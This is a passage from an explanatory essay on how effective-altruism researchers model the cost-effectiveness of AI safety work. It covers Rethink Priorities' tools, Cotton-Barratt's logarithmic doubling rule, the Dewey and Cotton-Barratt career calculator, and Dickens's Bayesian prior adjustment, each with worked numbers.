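In a 2023 companion report, Laura Duffy, who worked on the tool at Rethink Priorities, applied similar assumptions to twelve hypothetical projects costing $100 million each. She counted only benefits to people over the next 120 to 180 years, to test whether existential risk work is worth funding without any claims about the distant future. The projects are not specific to AI, and she chose the numbers to span the estimates that effective altruists consider plausible.

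The table shows six of the twelve, with the implied price of a basis point added.

| Project | Chance of any effect | Chance an effect is good | Basis points per $1 billion, if good | Expected basis points per $1 billion | Years of healthy life per $1,000 | Implied price per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5 to 5 | 0.2 | 13 | $5 billion |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5 to 5 | 1.6 | 188 | $625 million |
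| 5 | 90% | 55% | 1 to 10 | 1.5 | 200 | $670 million |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5 to 15 | 7.2 | 844 | $140 million |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 50 to 150 | 72 | 8,525 | $14 million |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 500 to 1,000 | 567 | 67,125 | $1.8 million |

Duffy scaled the risk reductions to $1 billion by assuming no diminishing returns, so the results are close to linear. From project 4 onwards, each expected basis point per $1 billion is worth between about 117 and 133 years of healthy life per $1,000. As in the tool, a person's view of alignment difficulty can affect the results only through the chance of an effect or the basis points per $1 billion.

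She considered projects 10 to 12 implausible because they remove more risk than even optimistic researchers usually project. The best project she considered possible removes 7.2 basis points of risk per $1 billion. Zhang's price of $100 million per basis point is equivalent to 10 basis points per $1 billion, so none of the projects she considered possible would meet it. NunoSempere's median for technical AI safety research, $27 million per basis point, is equivalent to 37. These researchers belong to the same small community and estimated similar quantities within a few years of each other, so differences in information can't easily explain the gap.

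Judged only by average value, a project has to remove more than about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion to be ten times as good as the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. The foundation provides 19 years of healthy life per $1,000. Campaigns to free hens from cages provide 1,132 if hens count for as much as Rethink Priorities' research on animal welfare suggests, and only the implausible projects do better. If hens count for much less, the figure falls to 73, which projects 4 and 5 beat comfortably.

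Duffy then considered donors who are averse to the worst states of the world, to making no difference or doing harm, or to acting on very uncertain probabilities. Projects 4 and 5 have almost the same average value, but 45% of project 5's effects are harmful, compared with 10% of project 4's. For a donor who is even slightly averse to making no difference or doing harm, project 5 is worse than doing nothing. Project 4 is still better than doing nothing at small to moderate levels of this aversion, although it may then be no more than ten times as good as bednets.

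A donor can also judge a project by how much it changes the probability of catastrophe, even if it never prevents an actual one. Projects 4 and 7 then keep a high value even for a donor who dislikes uncertain probabilities, because they have a 90% chance of having an effect, and that effect is usually good. The megaproject in the 2023 tool has neither advantage. Its scores ranged from −56 to 154 years of healthy life per $1,000 across the tool's various attitudes to risk, and the user who recorded them concluded that the priority should be to find out whether such work helps or harms.

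### The 2026 model

When Rethink Priorities launched its Cross-Cause Fund in May 2026, it also released the Donor Compass, a quiz that recommends how to split donations based on the user's values. Both use a new model that calculates the value of whole funds, including funds that work on AI, from estimates of the projects they support.

For these catastrophic-risk funds, the model assumes a "time of perils", in which risk is unusually high now and falls if humanity survives the next period. This is the condition under which a high present risk makes safety work more valuable. Duffy told a commenter that the assumption made the far future easier to calculate and matched the views of many people in the field, but acknowledged that the risk might never fall, or might rise and fall repeatedly. Under this assumption, any meaningful weight on effects more than 500 years away gives the funds enormous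 scores, so the model combines 14 sets of values and beliefs, five of which ignore everything after the first century.

Transformative AI also affects the other causes, for example by making today's charities obsolete. Rethink Priorities therefore cuts the value of all non-AI work by 40%. A staff member chose this figure after informal conversations with people who work on AI and on comparing causes. Raising the cut to 90% shifts little additional money to AI, partly because each fund's returns diminish and partly because cautious donors avoid projects that are unlikely to succeed.

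The main change for alignment difficulty is each fund's diminishing-returns curve. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a program that allocates an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million, with each step going to the funds that currently score best. After each step, the recipient's score drops along its curve, and a fund whose curve reaches zero gets nothing more.

How quickly a fund loses value can matter as much as its starting score. Suppose an AI fund starts out three times as good as a single alternative. If it loses half its value with every $20 million, it receives the first $32 million, and after that the two funds share the money. If it loses half its value with every $100 million, it receives the first $158 million. A person who thinks alignment requires a great deal of work might lower the fund's starting score and slow its decline, and these changes push the allocation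 in opposite directions. The 2023 tool could not represent the slower decline.

The diminishing-returns curves come from Rethink Priorities' own staff, outside experts and the managers of the funds. They describe how quickly a fund runs out of good grants at the scale of tens of millions of dollars, not how much total effort it would take to make advanced AI safe. A fund might run out of its best applicants long before the field came close to solving the problem. How much particular projects can reduce extinction risk remains an uncertain input, and Rethink Priorities is less confident in its split among catastrophic-risk funds than in its other splits.

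Extra money might bring diminishing returns because a fund's projects become less likely to succeed or because they become more likely to do harm. Rethink Priorities notes that its model's curves do not distinguish between these reasons, although a cautious donor would treat them differently. The distinction matters particularly for AI policy, where several groups try to influence the same governments and one badly judged campaign could damage the others.

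## Why do several models assume the same gain from each doubling of effort?

Rethink Priorities could ask fund managers how quickly they would run out of good grants, but nobody can answer the equivalent question about AI safety as a whole. Several models therefore use the doubling rule, in which each doubling of the field's total effort removes the same amount of risk.

Cotton-Barratt derived this rule in 2014 from our ignorance of how much effort a problem needs, not from evidence about how research works.

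### How ignorance leads to a logarithm

The derivation starts from his unknown threshold D. Suppose people think D lies between a lower limit a and an upper limit b, and hold a log-uniform prior over that range. D is then as likely to fall between 100 and 1,000 as between 10,000 and 100,000. The higher range contains a hundred times as many possible values, so each value in it gets about a hundredth of the probability. In general, the probability density at D is 1 / (D × ln(b/a)), where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up the density from a to X gives the chance that X is enough effort:

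P(X) = ln(X/a) / ln(b/a)

One more unit of effort raises this chance by the slope of the curve:

P′(X) = 1 / (X × ln(b/a))

The chance of success rises with effort X at a rate proportional to 1/X, so a unit of effort adds half as much in a field that has done twice as much work. Doubling the effort from X to 2X raises the chance of success by ln 2 / ln(b/a). That gain doesn't depend on X, so every doubling between the limits a and b adds the same amount.

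For example, suppose that making advanced AI safe takes between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. Each of the four orders of magnitude in this range has 25% of the probability, which satisfies Cotton-Barratt's rough test for this much ignorance. Since ln(b/a) is 9.21, each doubling of effort adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success.

| Total effort (researcher-years) | Chance that it is enough | Gain from one more researcher-year | The same gain if researchers know they have not succeeded yet |
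|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 1 in 920 | 1 in 920 |
| 1,000 | 25% | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 6,900 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 1 in 92,000 | 1 in 46,000 |
| 100,000 | 75% | 1 in 920,000 | 1 in 230,000 |

The last column corrects for past failure. If 10,000 researcher-years have gone by without a solution, and researchers would have recognised one, then D must be above 10,000. The remaining probability covers only two orders of magnitude, so the next doubling has a 15% chance of success instead of 7.5%. It's unclear whether this correction applies to alignment, because researchers might not be able to tell whether a method works until someone builds a system powerful enough to test it. In that case, the third column is the right one.

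Because the threshold is all or nothing, a donor who funds the doubling from 10,000 to 20,000 researcher-years gets a 7.5% chance of complete success.

Cotton-Barratt gets a similar answer from a more extreme assumption, that we know nothing about the scale of a problem. Our belief about the effort required should then look the same at every scale. After z units of effort have failed, that belief becomes a Pareto distribution, and the next unit has a chance α/z of solving the problem, where α sets how quickly the probability falls for very large requirements. Fallenstein and Mennen had proposed this form for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. Both versions contain 1/z, but Cotton-Barratt thinks people may find it easier to guess the largest plausible requirement than α. The Pareto version also assumes that the problem has a solution, and some problems turn out to be impossible.

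A log-uniform prior approximates real beliefs about D, which probably form a smooth hump on a logarithmic scale, as in models that use a log-normal distribution. In Cotton-Barratt's illustration, the log-uniform prior is within about a factor of two of the hump over the central range. He presents it as a crude tool that could still improve on many existing estimates.

### Whole fields of research

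Cotton-Barratt argues separately that actual progress across a whole field of problems also tends to be logarithmic. Researchers make the easiest and most valuable discoveries first, and the rest take more resources. If a field's resources grow exponentially, logarithmic returns then produce steady progress over time. He notes that the US has approved new drugs at a roughly constant rate while spending on developing them has grown exponentially, though he doesn't claim that a shortage of easy discoveries explains all of this.

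The same reasoning implies slow progress in AI safety. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* cites a count showing that the technical side of the field grows by about 21% a year, so it doubles roughly every 3.6 years. If each doubling removes 5% of the risk, the field removes about 1.4% of the risk per year, whether it has 1,000 people or 100,000.

Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher than the logarithmic pattern predicts early in a field's life and lower near the end. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields and a square-root relationship in new ones. Under a square-root relationship, each doubling brings 41% more progress than the doubling before it. AI safety was a very new field when people began to apply the logarithmic rule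 to it, so the rule may have undervalued growth. However, Cotton-Barratt doubts that counting contributors is a good way to measure progress.

### A calculator for one career

Daniel Dewey told Cotton-Barratt that he had no good way to estimate the chance that one more AI safety researcher would avert a catastrophe. Their answer, in *How much does work in AI safety help the world?*, was an online calculator that breaks the question into easier ones. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, later reused it and set out its arithmetic. The inputs are:

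- R, the total existential risk from highly capable AI, allowing for all the safety work that people will do anyway
- N, the size of the safety community by the time developers build potentially risky systems
- s, the share of the remaining bad scenarios that people would avert by doubling the total amount of safety work
- k, the number of researchers the eventual community gains when one person joins today, which is 1 if the newcomer neither attracts nor discourages others

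The chance that one extra researcher averts a catastrophe is then approximately:

R × (s / N) × k

Suppose the risk is 10%, the community will have 500 people, doubling its work would avert 3% of bad scenarios, and k is 1. The chance is then 0.1 × 0.03 / 500, or about 1 in 167,000. If each newcomer eventually adds 2.3 people to the field, including themselves, the chance rises to about 1 in 72,000.

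Dividing s by N gives the average effect of the 500 people who would double the community. Under logarithmic returns, the first of them adds s / (N × ln 2), which is 1.44 times the average, so Denkenberger and colleagues include a factor of 1.4.

Dewey and Cotton-Barratt suggested comparing the result with 1 in 10 billion. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, and together they seem to have a lot of influence over the future, so a career with a much smaller chance of averting catastrophe probably wastes a person's share of that influence. This threshold is very low. In the example with k equal to 1, the result is 60,000 times higher, and s could fall to 0.00005% before the result dropped below the threshold. Dewey and Cotton-Barratt expected the answers to be correct only to within a few orders of magnitude, but an error of that size would still leave this result above the threshold.

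Difficulty enters the calculator through s, and users may not realise how strong a claim they are making. Under a log-uniform prior, the share of remaining failures that a doubling averts is ln 2 / ln(b/X), where X is the effort that people will make anyway. A user's answer for s therefore implies a value for b, the largest amount of effort the problem might need:

| Share of remaining bad scenarios that a doubling averts | Doublings needed to avert all of them | Largest possible requirement, as a multiple of expected effort |
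|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 20 | 1 million |
| 3% | 33 | 10 billion |
| 1% | 100 | 10³⁰ |

A person who enters 3% probably thinks that safety research can't prevent some of the bad scenarios, for example because companies would ignore the results. They are unlikely to believe that alignment might need ten billion times the expected effort. If research can prevent only 30% of the scenarios, and those need up to 1,000 times the expected effort, s is also 3%. The calculator gives both users the same answer, although the one who thinks research can prevent only 30% of the scenarios should care much more about whether companies adopt the research.

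Commenters on the calculator objected that it considers only the community's eventual size. One expected the earliest work to be the most valuable per person, since adding people later can't speed up some research. The developers replied that this probably changed the answer by less than a factor of ten, because anything that makes the eventual community larger usually makes it larger along the way. Dewey agreed that the calculator ignores early researchers' influence on a field's direction and the difference between work that people can do in parallel and work that has to happen in sequence. He thought a later version might include these, but that doing so could complicate what would always be a rough estimate.

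Another commenter said the calculator had replaced one confusing number with two, the total risk and the effect of doubling (s). Someone replied that both were still hard, but that it was much easier to give a reasonable range for each, and the commenter accepted that this was progress. I think the reply is right about the total risk, which many people have tried to estimate. It is less convincing about s, because saying what twice the work would achieve requires a view of the whole problem.

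### AI that arrives early or late

For most research problems, someone will probably find a solution eventually, and extra work brings it forward. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) therefore models how much sooner the solution arrives. In AI safety, a solution that arrives after the catastrophe is useless, so success depends on the total effort made by the time people need the solution.

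Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, uses this to compare two kinds of safety work. Some work helps if human-level AI arrives within 20 years, and other work helps if it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. The value of either kind is the probability of facing that situation multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves the problem. Logarithmic returns make this chance proportional to 1/r, where r is the total effort that the problem will have received by its deadline:

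Value of early-AI work / value of late-AI work = (p_early / p_late) × (n_early / n_late) × (r_late / r_early)

Here p is the probability of each situation, and n is how useful today's work will turn out to be, which matters since people can foresee near problems better than distant ones.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the median estimates, early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, and late AI would receive ten times as much effort. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so a unit of work on early AI, though it was less likely, was about three times as valuable as a unit of work on late AI.

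Cotton-Barratt also considered the possibility that work today attracts more work later. If effort on each problem grows exponentially, a 1% increase now is still a 1% increase at the deadline. Under logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whatever the deadline, so the comparison depends on the work already done instead of total future effort. The median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much work so far. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work on late AI about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two calculations.

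The full model has a term for how hard each problem is, but the simple version omits it because it makes so little difference. Under a log-uniform prior, difficulty affects the gain from extra work only through ln(b/a), which is proportional to the number of orders of magnitude that the amount of work required might span. If one problem spans six and the other three, the gain differs only by a factor of two. The estimates of r_late / r_early ranged from 1.4 to 30, so a forecast of how many people will work on a problem can matter much more than an estimate of its difficulty.

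This result depends on the logarithm, an assumption that Cotton-Barratt warns "was doing quite a bit of work". If returns followed a square root instead, the value of extra work would be proportional to 1/√r, and the factor of ten would shrink to 3.2. The first comparison would then give 1.04, making early and late work about equally valuable. The inputs matter even more, since the result ranges from 0.12 with the lowest estimate for each term to 153 with the highest.

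The 20-year window runs to 2035, and researchers in 2015 thought AI was unlikely to arrive by then. But the default settings of the 2026 careers calculator put advanced AI at around 2033, though that date comes from a 2023 forecast. If early AI is twice as likely as late AI and the other terms stay the same, the first comparison gives 30 instead of 3.3.

The Future of Life Institute gave Cotton-Barratt a $119,670 grant, *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, for a fuller model. The model would cover uncertainty about when human-level AI arrives, what kind of system it is and whether better systems quickly replace it. He planned to measure near-sightedness by how well people had predicted ways to deal with earlier challenges, and to ask experts for some of the other numbers. The plan includes diminishing returns but doesn't mention testing what form they take.

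### How later estimates used the rule

In 2017 the Oxford Prioritisation Project, a group that used models to compare charities, estimated the value of donating to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does mathematical research on AI safety. The group estimated what one more researcher achieves using inputs from Dewey and Cotton-Barratt's calculator. It appears to have used the plain average, s / N, since Denkenberger and colleagues say their factor of 1.4 is an increase on the original model.

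The group used a different form for MIRI's own research. *A model of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute* represents the chance that MIRI solves its research agenda as a beta distribution, a curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with an average of 18% and most of the probability between 10% and 27%. Because this is a single chance for the whole agenda, it isn't enough on its own to estimate what the next donation adds.

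One commenter thought the agenda was harder than almost any of the famous unsolved problems in mathematics and put its chance of success at around one in a million. Another replied that researchers solve the questions they set themselves far more often than that. The beta distribution gives almost no weight to the sceptic's figure, while a log-uniform prior would give it some. However, the average changes little unless the sceptic is probably right. Giving the sceptic's view a 10% weight lowers the average from 18% to about 16%.

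#### Resilient foods

Denkenberger and colleagues compared AI safety with resilient foods, which are foods such as mushrooms that people could produce if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun. The AI side of their Monte Carlo model uses the calculator's formula, and their average inputs are:

- a risk of about 5.4%, which combines two estimates: 26% of a 16% total existential risk, with two-thirds of the weight, and a direct estimate of 8% with the rest
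- a community of 500 researchers
- a 3% share of bad scenarios averted by doubling the work, with a 90% interval from 0.1% to 10%
- 2.3 researchers eventually added for each person who joins now
- a cost of $6 million per researcher over a career

Multiplying the averages gives 0.054 × (0.03 / 500) × 1.4 × 2.3, or about a tenth of a basis point per researcher. At $6 million per researcher, this comes to about $57 million per basis point, within a factor of two of the $100 million that Zhang was comfortable paying. Their 90% interval runs from about $10 million to $5 billion.

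The model comparing resilient foods with AI safety also assumes logarithmic returns for resilient foods, so the value of the next dollar is proportional to one divided by the total spent so far. It evaluates AI safety at total spending of about $3 billion, the cost of 500 careers. Less than $1 million had gone directly to resilient foods, so the next dollar there looked extremely valuable. In the version of the model that draws on a survey of researchers, the next dollar for resilient foods is 400 times as cost-effective as a dollar for AI safety. Once spending on resilient foods reaches $100 million, it is only six times as cost-effective.

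The result therefore depends heavily on what counts as past effort. The researchers acknowledge that companies may have spent tens of millions of dollars on mushrooms and similar foods for other reasons. If $30 million of that spending counts and the $100 million programme still achieves the same total, the advantage of the next dollar falls from 400 times to about 40 times. The researchers respond that the first steps, such as getting information to leaders during a disaster, would be very cheap and should come before the research. All four have links to work on resilient foods, though two have also published on AI safety. They say that uncertainty about the models greatly reduces their confidence in the comparison.

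#### Jordan Taylor's career table

Jordan Taylor's 2022 career table divided the field's 10% chance of success equally among its researchers. A commenter objected to this average and proposed assuming the same gain from each doubling of quality-adjusted effort. If a doubling removes 5% to 10% of the risk, dividing that reduction by the size of the field gives the contribution of the average person in that doubling. Taylor's method divides 10% by the same number, so the commenter expected similar but slightly smaller results.

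Taylor responded by adding a correction for marginal impact, but used a different curve, in which the value of each additional researcher falls exponentially. The user sets the rate by estimating the effect of halving the community. In the earlier example, 1,000 researchers have a 10% chance of success and 500 have an 8% chance. Under an exponential curve fitted to these numbers, the next researcher adds 18% of the average contribution, compared with 29% under a logarithmic curve. The curves differ more as the field grows. Doubling from 1,000 researchers to 2,000 adds 0.6 percentage points under the exponential curve and 2 points under the logarithmic one. The exponential curve also never rises above 10.7%, which implies that the field has already achieved most of what it ever could.

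Another commenter doubted that anyone could write down the right curve. Someone might think that no single researcher could solve alignment, however talented, but that a large organisation of excellent people could. They would expect returns to increase with size, at least for a while. But a hundredfold increase in talent is only about seven doublings, so a logarithmic curve that starts from a very low chance of success would give it little value.

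The 2026 careers calculator uses the commenter's suggestion directly, with a default of 5% per doubling. Its creator, a first-year university student, found no other framework to use. Users have to decide whether the percentage applies to the original risk or to the risk that remains. If each doubling removes 10% of the original risk, which matches a log-uniform prior, ten doublings remove all of it. If each removes 10% of the remaining risk, which matches a Pareto distribution, ten doublings remove 65% of the original risk. At 5% the difference is smaller, with ten doublings removing 50% in the first case and 40% in the second.

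Commenters also pointed out that the calculator doesn't allow for safety research that does harm, for example by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. The student suggested a 90% chance that a doubling lowers risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises risk by 10%. On average, each doubling then lowers risk by 8%, so the possibility of harm barely changes the estimate unless harm is much more likely than 10%. The critic thought that understanding how past safety research had done harm was more important than adjusting the calculator.

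### When the rule fails

Cotton-Barratt noted in 2014 that doublings of effort don't bring equal gains when people know something about the limits of a problem. For example, a project might combine an uncertain part with a long, predictable one. Effort then achieves nothing until it covers the predictable part, and success may become much more likely soon afterward. In the opposite case, people know a slow method that will certainly work. The chance of success rises gradually as they look for a faster method, then jumps to 100% once they have put in enough effort to complete the slow one.

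He later gave COVID-19 as a real example in a forum comment. When the disease appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. The rule implies that going from $1 million to $2 million should have helped as much as going from $100 billion to $200 billion. But $2 million could never have paid to distribute vaccines to billions of people, so the first doubling had almost no chance of solving the problem. He described logarithmic returns as essentially an ignorance prior, which people should abandon when they understand how a problem is structured.

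Alignment might have a similar structure. Even if researchers find a method that works, companies might need a lot of predictable engineering and testing to apply it. The table below adds a fixed 10,000 researcher-years of such work to the earlier example with a range of 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years.

| Total effort (researcher-years) | Chance of success with the uncertain part only | Chance of success with 10,000 researcher-years of extra work |
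|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 42% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0% |
| 20,000 | 58% | 50% |
| 40,000 | 65% | 62% |
| 80,000 | 73% | 71% |

With the extra work, doubling from 5,000 to 10,000 researcher-years adds nothing by itself, and doubling again to 20,000 adds 50 percentage points. An estimator who assumes logarithmic returns would undervalue that second doubling by a factor of more than six. Beyond 20,000 researcher-years, the two columns converge and the rule is a good approximation again.

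Early effort could still be valuable if it persuades other people to contribute later, and Cotton-Barratt thinks this can restore something like logarithmic returns. For COVID-19, governments were obviously going to spend far more than $2 million whatever the first researchers did. In AI safety, early work may have had more influence on later funding, but that is a claim about how the field grows, which a doubling model doesn't test.

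The forum essay that supplied the definitions of importance, tractability and neglectedness also uses the doubling rule, to argue that problems differ much less in tractability than people assume. Its baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved if resources double. A problem ten times less tractable would have a 1% chance per doubling, so it would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach a 10% chance. The essay argues that people could do better than that on most problems that have a solution, even very hard ones such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture in mathematics. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be solved by a single doubling, and such opportunities are rare. Most problems should therefore have between a 1% and a 100% chance of being solved per doubling.

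If this is right, a person who is very pessimistic about alignment should still enter at least 1% in Dewey and Cotton-Barratt's calculator, so the 0.1% at the bottom of the range used for the comparison with resilient foods would be too low. The essay also supports the rule with evidence from mathematics, where the share of open conjectures proved each year has stayed roughly constant while the number of mathematicians has grown exponentially. But mathematicians work on many conjectures at once and tend to choose ones they have some idea how to approach, so this is better evidence about fields than about a single problem such as alignment.

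The essay allows exceptions. Paying people to haul away a pile of rubbish, for example, has roughly constant returns. Other problems have no solution, or nobody knows where to start, as with teleportation, which would first require new physics. Much of the disagreement about alignment is over whether it belongs in this second group. Someone who thinks current methods can't control AI systems much more capable than people may expect the next doubling of research on those methods to achieve almost nothing. They could still apply the rule to the search for a new approach, since nobody knows how much effort that would take either. X would then be only the effort spent on that search, and could be far smaller than the field's total headcount suggests.

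## What happens when the total work required is treated as unknown?

Cotton-Barratt derived a success function from ignorance about the required effort. Michael Dickens, who writes about where to donate, also treated the requirement as unknown in his 2016 model, but he added a second step that treats a wide range of possible requirements as a reason to distrust the whole estimate.

### From a range of hours to a discounted score

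Dickens wanted to compare cash transfers, bednets, animal campaigns and AI safety research on one scale. He measures each against the good that GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people, does directly with the same money. For AI safety, the inputs include the chance that AI causes extinction, the eventual size of the safety community, the value of the far future and the amount of work needed to prevent an unfriendly AI, one whose values people would not favour.

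Users enter the low and high ends of their 80% interval for each input, and the spreadsheet fits a log-normal distribution to the two numbers. The distribution's σ, or width on a logarithmic scale, is the number of orders of magnitude between the two ends, divided by 2.56. For example, an interval from 10,000 to 100 million hours spans four orders of magnitude, so its σ is 1.56.

Dickens set σ for the required work at 1.7. If he measured it in orders of magnitude, as he did elsewhere in the project, the top of his 80% interval is about 23,000 times the bottom. This uncertainty carries over into the estimated value of an hour of research. When a model multiplies or divides independent log-normal inputs, the squares of their σs add, so if the other inputs have a combined σ of 2, the whole estimate has a σ of √(1.7² + 2²), or about 2.6.

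The second step responds to an argument in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). GiveWell, a charity evaluator, thought that donors who relied on explicit expected-value formulas were often making a fundamental mistake, and it preferred strong evidence to a high apparent value. Dickens keeps the formulas and tries to build that preference into them. He starts with a prior, a belief about how good interventions of a certain type usually are, and treats each estimate as a noisy measurement of one such intervention. The noisier the measurement, the closer the final score stays to the prior, an effect statisticians call shrinkage.

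Dickens calculates the result numerically, adding up possible values as high as 10⁷⁵. When the prior and the estimate are both log-normal, a short formula gives the middle of the resulting distribution:

log(score) = w × log(estimate) + (1 − w) × log(prior median), where w = σ² / (σ² + s²)

Here σ is the width of the prior and s is the width of the estimate. The weight w is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a very uncertain one.

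### How Dickens chose the prior

In *On Priors*, Dickens (2016) set the median of the prior at 1, the value of GiveDirectly. He reasoned that he would never knowingly support anything worse, but that many things he found promising would turn out to be less effective than they looked.

Dickens set the width of the prior by comparing two poverty charities. GiveWell estimated at the time that the Against Malaria Foundation did 11 times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly. Because the evidence for GiveDirectly was stronger, Dickens considered $1 given to the malaria charity worth only $6 to $8 given to GiveDirectly. A prior with a σ of 0.5 and an estimate with a width of 0.3 give a score of 5.8, close to that range. His judgement about bednets and cash therefore determines how severely the model discounts AI safety estimates, which are far larger and much less certain.

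He also tried a Pareto prior, which gives more probability to extreme values. An estimate that reducing existential risk is 10⁴⁰ times as good as GiveDirectly, with a width of 2, scores 225 under the log-normal prior and about 94 quadrillion under the thinnest-tailed Pareto prior he tested. He rejected the Pareto version partly because he didn't find it plausible that a dollar for AI safety was worth $94 quadrillion given to GiveDirectly. He admitted this wasn't great reasoning and that he was very uncertain about the choice.

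### Two estimates with the same average

Suppose two projects are each estimated to be 1,000 times as good as GiveDirectly, but one estimate has a width of 0.5 and the other 1.5. The log-normal prior has a median of 1 and a σ of 0.5. The median and average of a wide log-normal distribution differ greatly, so the third row shows a wide estimate with the same average as the narrow one.

| Estimate | Median | Width | 80% interval | Plain average | Score after the prior |
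|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1,000 | 0.5 | 230 to 4,400 | 1,900 | 32 |
| Wide, same median | 1,000 | 1.5 | 12 to 84,000 | 389,000 | 2.0 |
| Wide, same average | 5 | 1.5 | 0.06 to 420 | 1,900 | 1.2 |

The narrow estimate gets the same weight as the prior, so its score falls halfway back towards 1 on a logarithmic scale. The wide estimates get a weight of 10%. A donor who ranks projects by their plain average would choose the project in the second row, because its long upper tail raises its average to 200 times that of the narrow one. After adjusting for the prior, its score is one-sixteenth of the narrow one's.

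An error in setting the width can outweigh everything else. Dickens originally used a width of 4 for AI safety because he had widened his ranges to allow for how often such estimates prove inaccurate. He then realised that the prior already allowed for this, so he was counting the same uncertainty twice. With a width of 4, the 10⁴⁰ estimate would score about 4 instead of 225.

### The published results

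Dickens's best guesses in May 2016 implied that AI safety research was about 10,000 times as good as GiveDirectly's direct effects and that animal advocacy was about 20,000 times as good. Before the adjustment for the prior, the estimate for AI safety was two orders of magnitude higher than the one for animal advocacy, but it was less certain, so the prior reversed the order.

When estimates are this large, reducing the width by 5% can more than offset making the estimate a hundred times smaller. For example, an estimate of 10⁴⁰ with a width of 2 scores 225, while an estimate of 10³⁸ with a width of 1.9 scores 289.

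The scores also depend heavily on the median of the prior. Dickens used a median of 10 for animal advocacy and 100 for effects on the far future, because he expected it to be easier to help groups that powerful people neglect. When he set every median to 1, animal advocacy scored 240 and AI safety 119. Lowering the far-future median by a factor of 100 lowered the AI safety score by a factor of about 84, which implies that the prior has about 96% of the weight and the detailed estimate about 4%.

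This makes the AI safety score surprisingly insensitive to alignment difficulty. If the value of an hour of research is inversely proportional to the work required, a tenfold increase in that work cuts the value of each hour to a tenth in a plain calculation. With a weight of 4%, it lowers the AI safety score by only about 9%. Dickens made a similar point to a commenter about the value of the future, saying that 10⁵⁴ and 10⁵⁵ don't look very different after the prior is applied.

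The model is much more sensitive to how certain the user is about the difficulty. Dickens found that AI safety would overtake animal advocacy if the σ for required work, measured in orders of magnitude, fell from 1.7 to about 1, which he called a pretty big reduction. The 80% interval would then span a factor of about 370 instead of about 23,000.

In the earlier example, where the other inputs have a width of 2, reducing the σ for required work from 1.7 to 1 raises the score from about 25 to about 80 for an estimate of 10⁴⁰. If the user also raises the estimate tenfold, the score is still 72. A user who is confident that alignment needs more work would therefore value safety research almost three times as highly as one whose estimate is moderate but very uncertain.

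The required work was one of several inputs that could change the ranking. AI safety also came out ahead when Dickens:

- assumed that animal advocacy doesn't make a "hedonium shockwave" more likely, meaning a future in which some civilisation or AI fills space with whatever matter produces the most happiness (AI safety was then about three times as good as The Humane League, an animal charity)
- assumed that such a future would not be good (about twice as good)
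- greatly increased the uncertainty about whether animal advocacy spreads good values into the far future, which he thought was defensible
- raised the σ of the prior from 0.5 to 3, which he thought was far too high

The order didn't change when he valued chicken suffering at a hundredth of human suffering, and the suffering of other animals proportionally less. He also didn't find any simple way to make global poverty look better than AI safety.

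Effective Altruism Concepts' *A Bayesian model for focus area selection* later summarised Dickens as concluding that forms of vegan advocacy have the largest effects on the long-term future. This is accurate, but the lead over AI safety was only a factor of two, and Dickens said it wasn't hard to change.

### Objections and corrections

Dickens had already reversed the ranking once before publication. An early version of the model favoured AI safety because it counted only good outcomes and ignored some benefits of persuading people to care about animals.

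He found another mistake in June 2016. The model had originally given its highest score, 100,000, to persuading AI researchers to care about animals, but an arithmetic error had inflated the unadjusted estimate by several orders of magnitude. After the correction, this work looked slightly worse than AI safety research. The prior had hidden most of the error, so the final score changed by little more than one order of magnitude.

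Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the government cost-benefit analysis described earlier, criticised many of the spreadsheet's numbers. He pointed out that it rated the physically ideal way of producing happiness as less efficient than a swarm of insects, which is a contradiction, because people could always use the insects. Dickens agreed that this was a mistake. Shulman also questioned the assumption that people would be a fifth as likely to fill space with suffering as with happiness, and Dickens reduced the ratio to a fiftieth.

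Shulman and Dickens disagreed more about the future of biological life. The spreadsheet gave a 40% chance to a future in which people settle many galaxies but create no significant machine intelligence, which Shulman found very unlikely. Dickens replied that nobody could be more than about 90% confident about a civilisation's technology a thousand years from now.

Two other criticisms bear more directly on safety work. Shulman noted that the model projected the research community growing many times over but attributed very little of that growth to today's researchers. If they are responsible for more of it, an additional researcher is worth more, however much work is required. Buck Shlegeris thought the model's estimate of the chance of death from AI was too low, because it came from a survey of experts, and that its projected size for the safety community was too high. He guessed that about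 50 people worked on AI safety at the time. Dickens agreed about the survey, but said he would be surprised if there were fewer than 200 researchers within 20 years. The 2025 count of 1,100 people exceeded that number in less than half the time.

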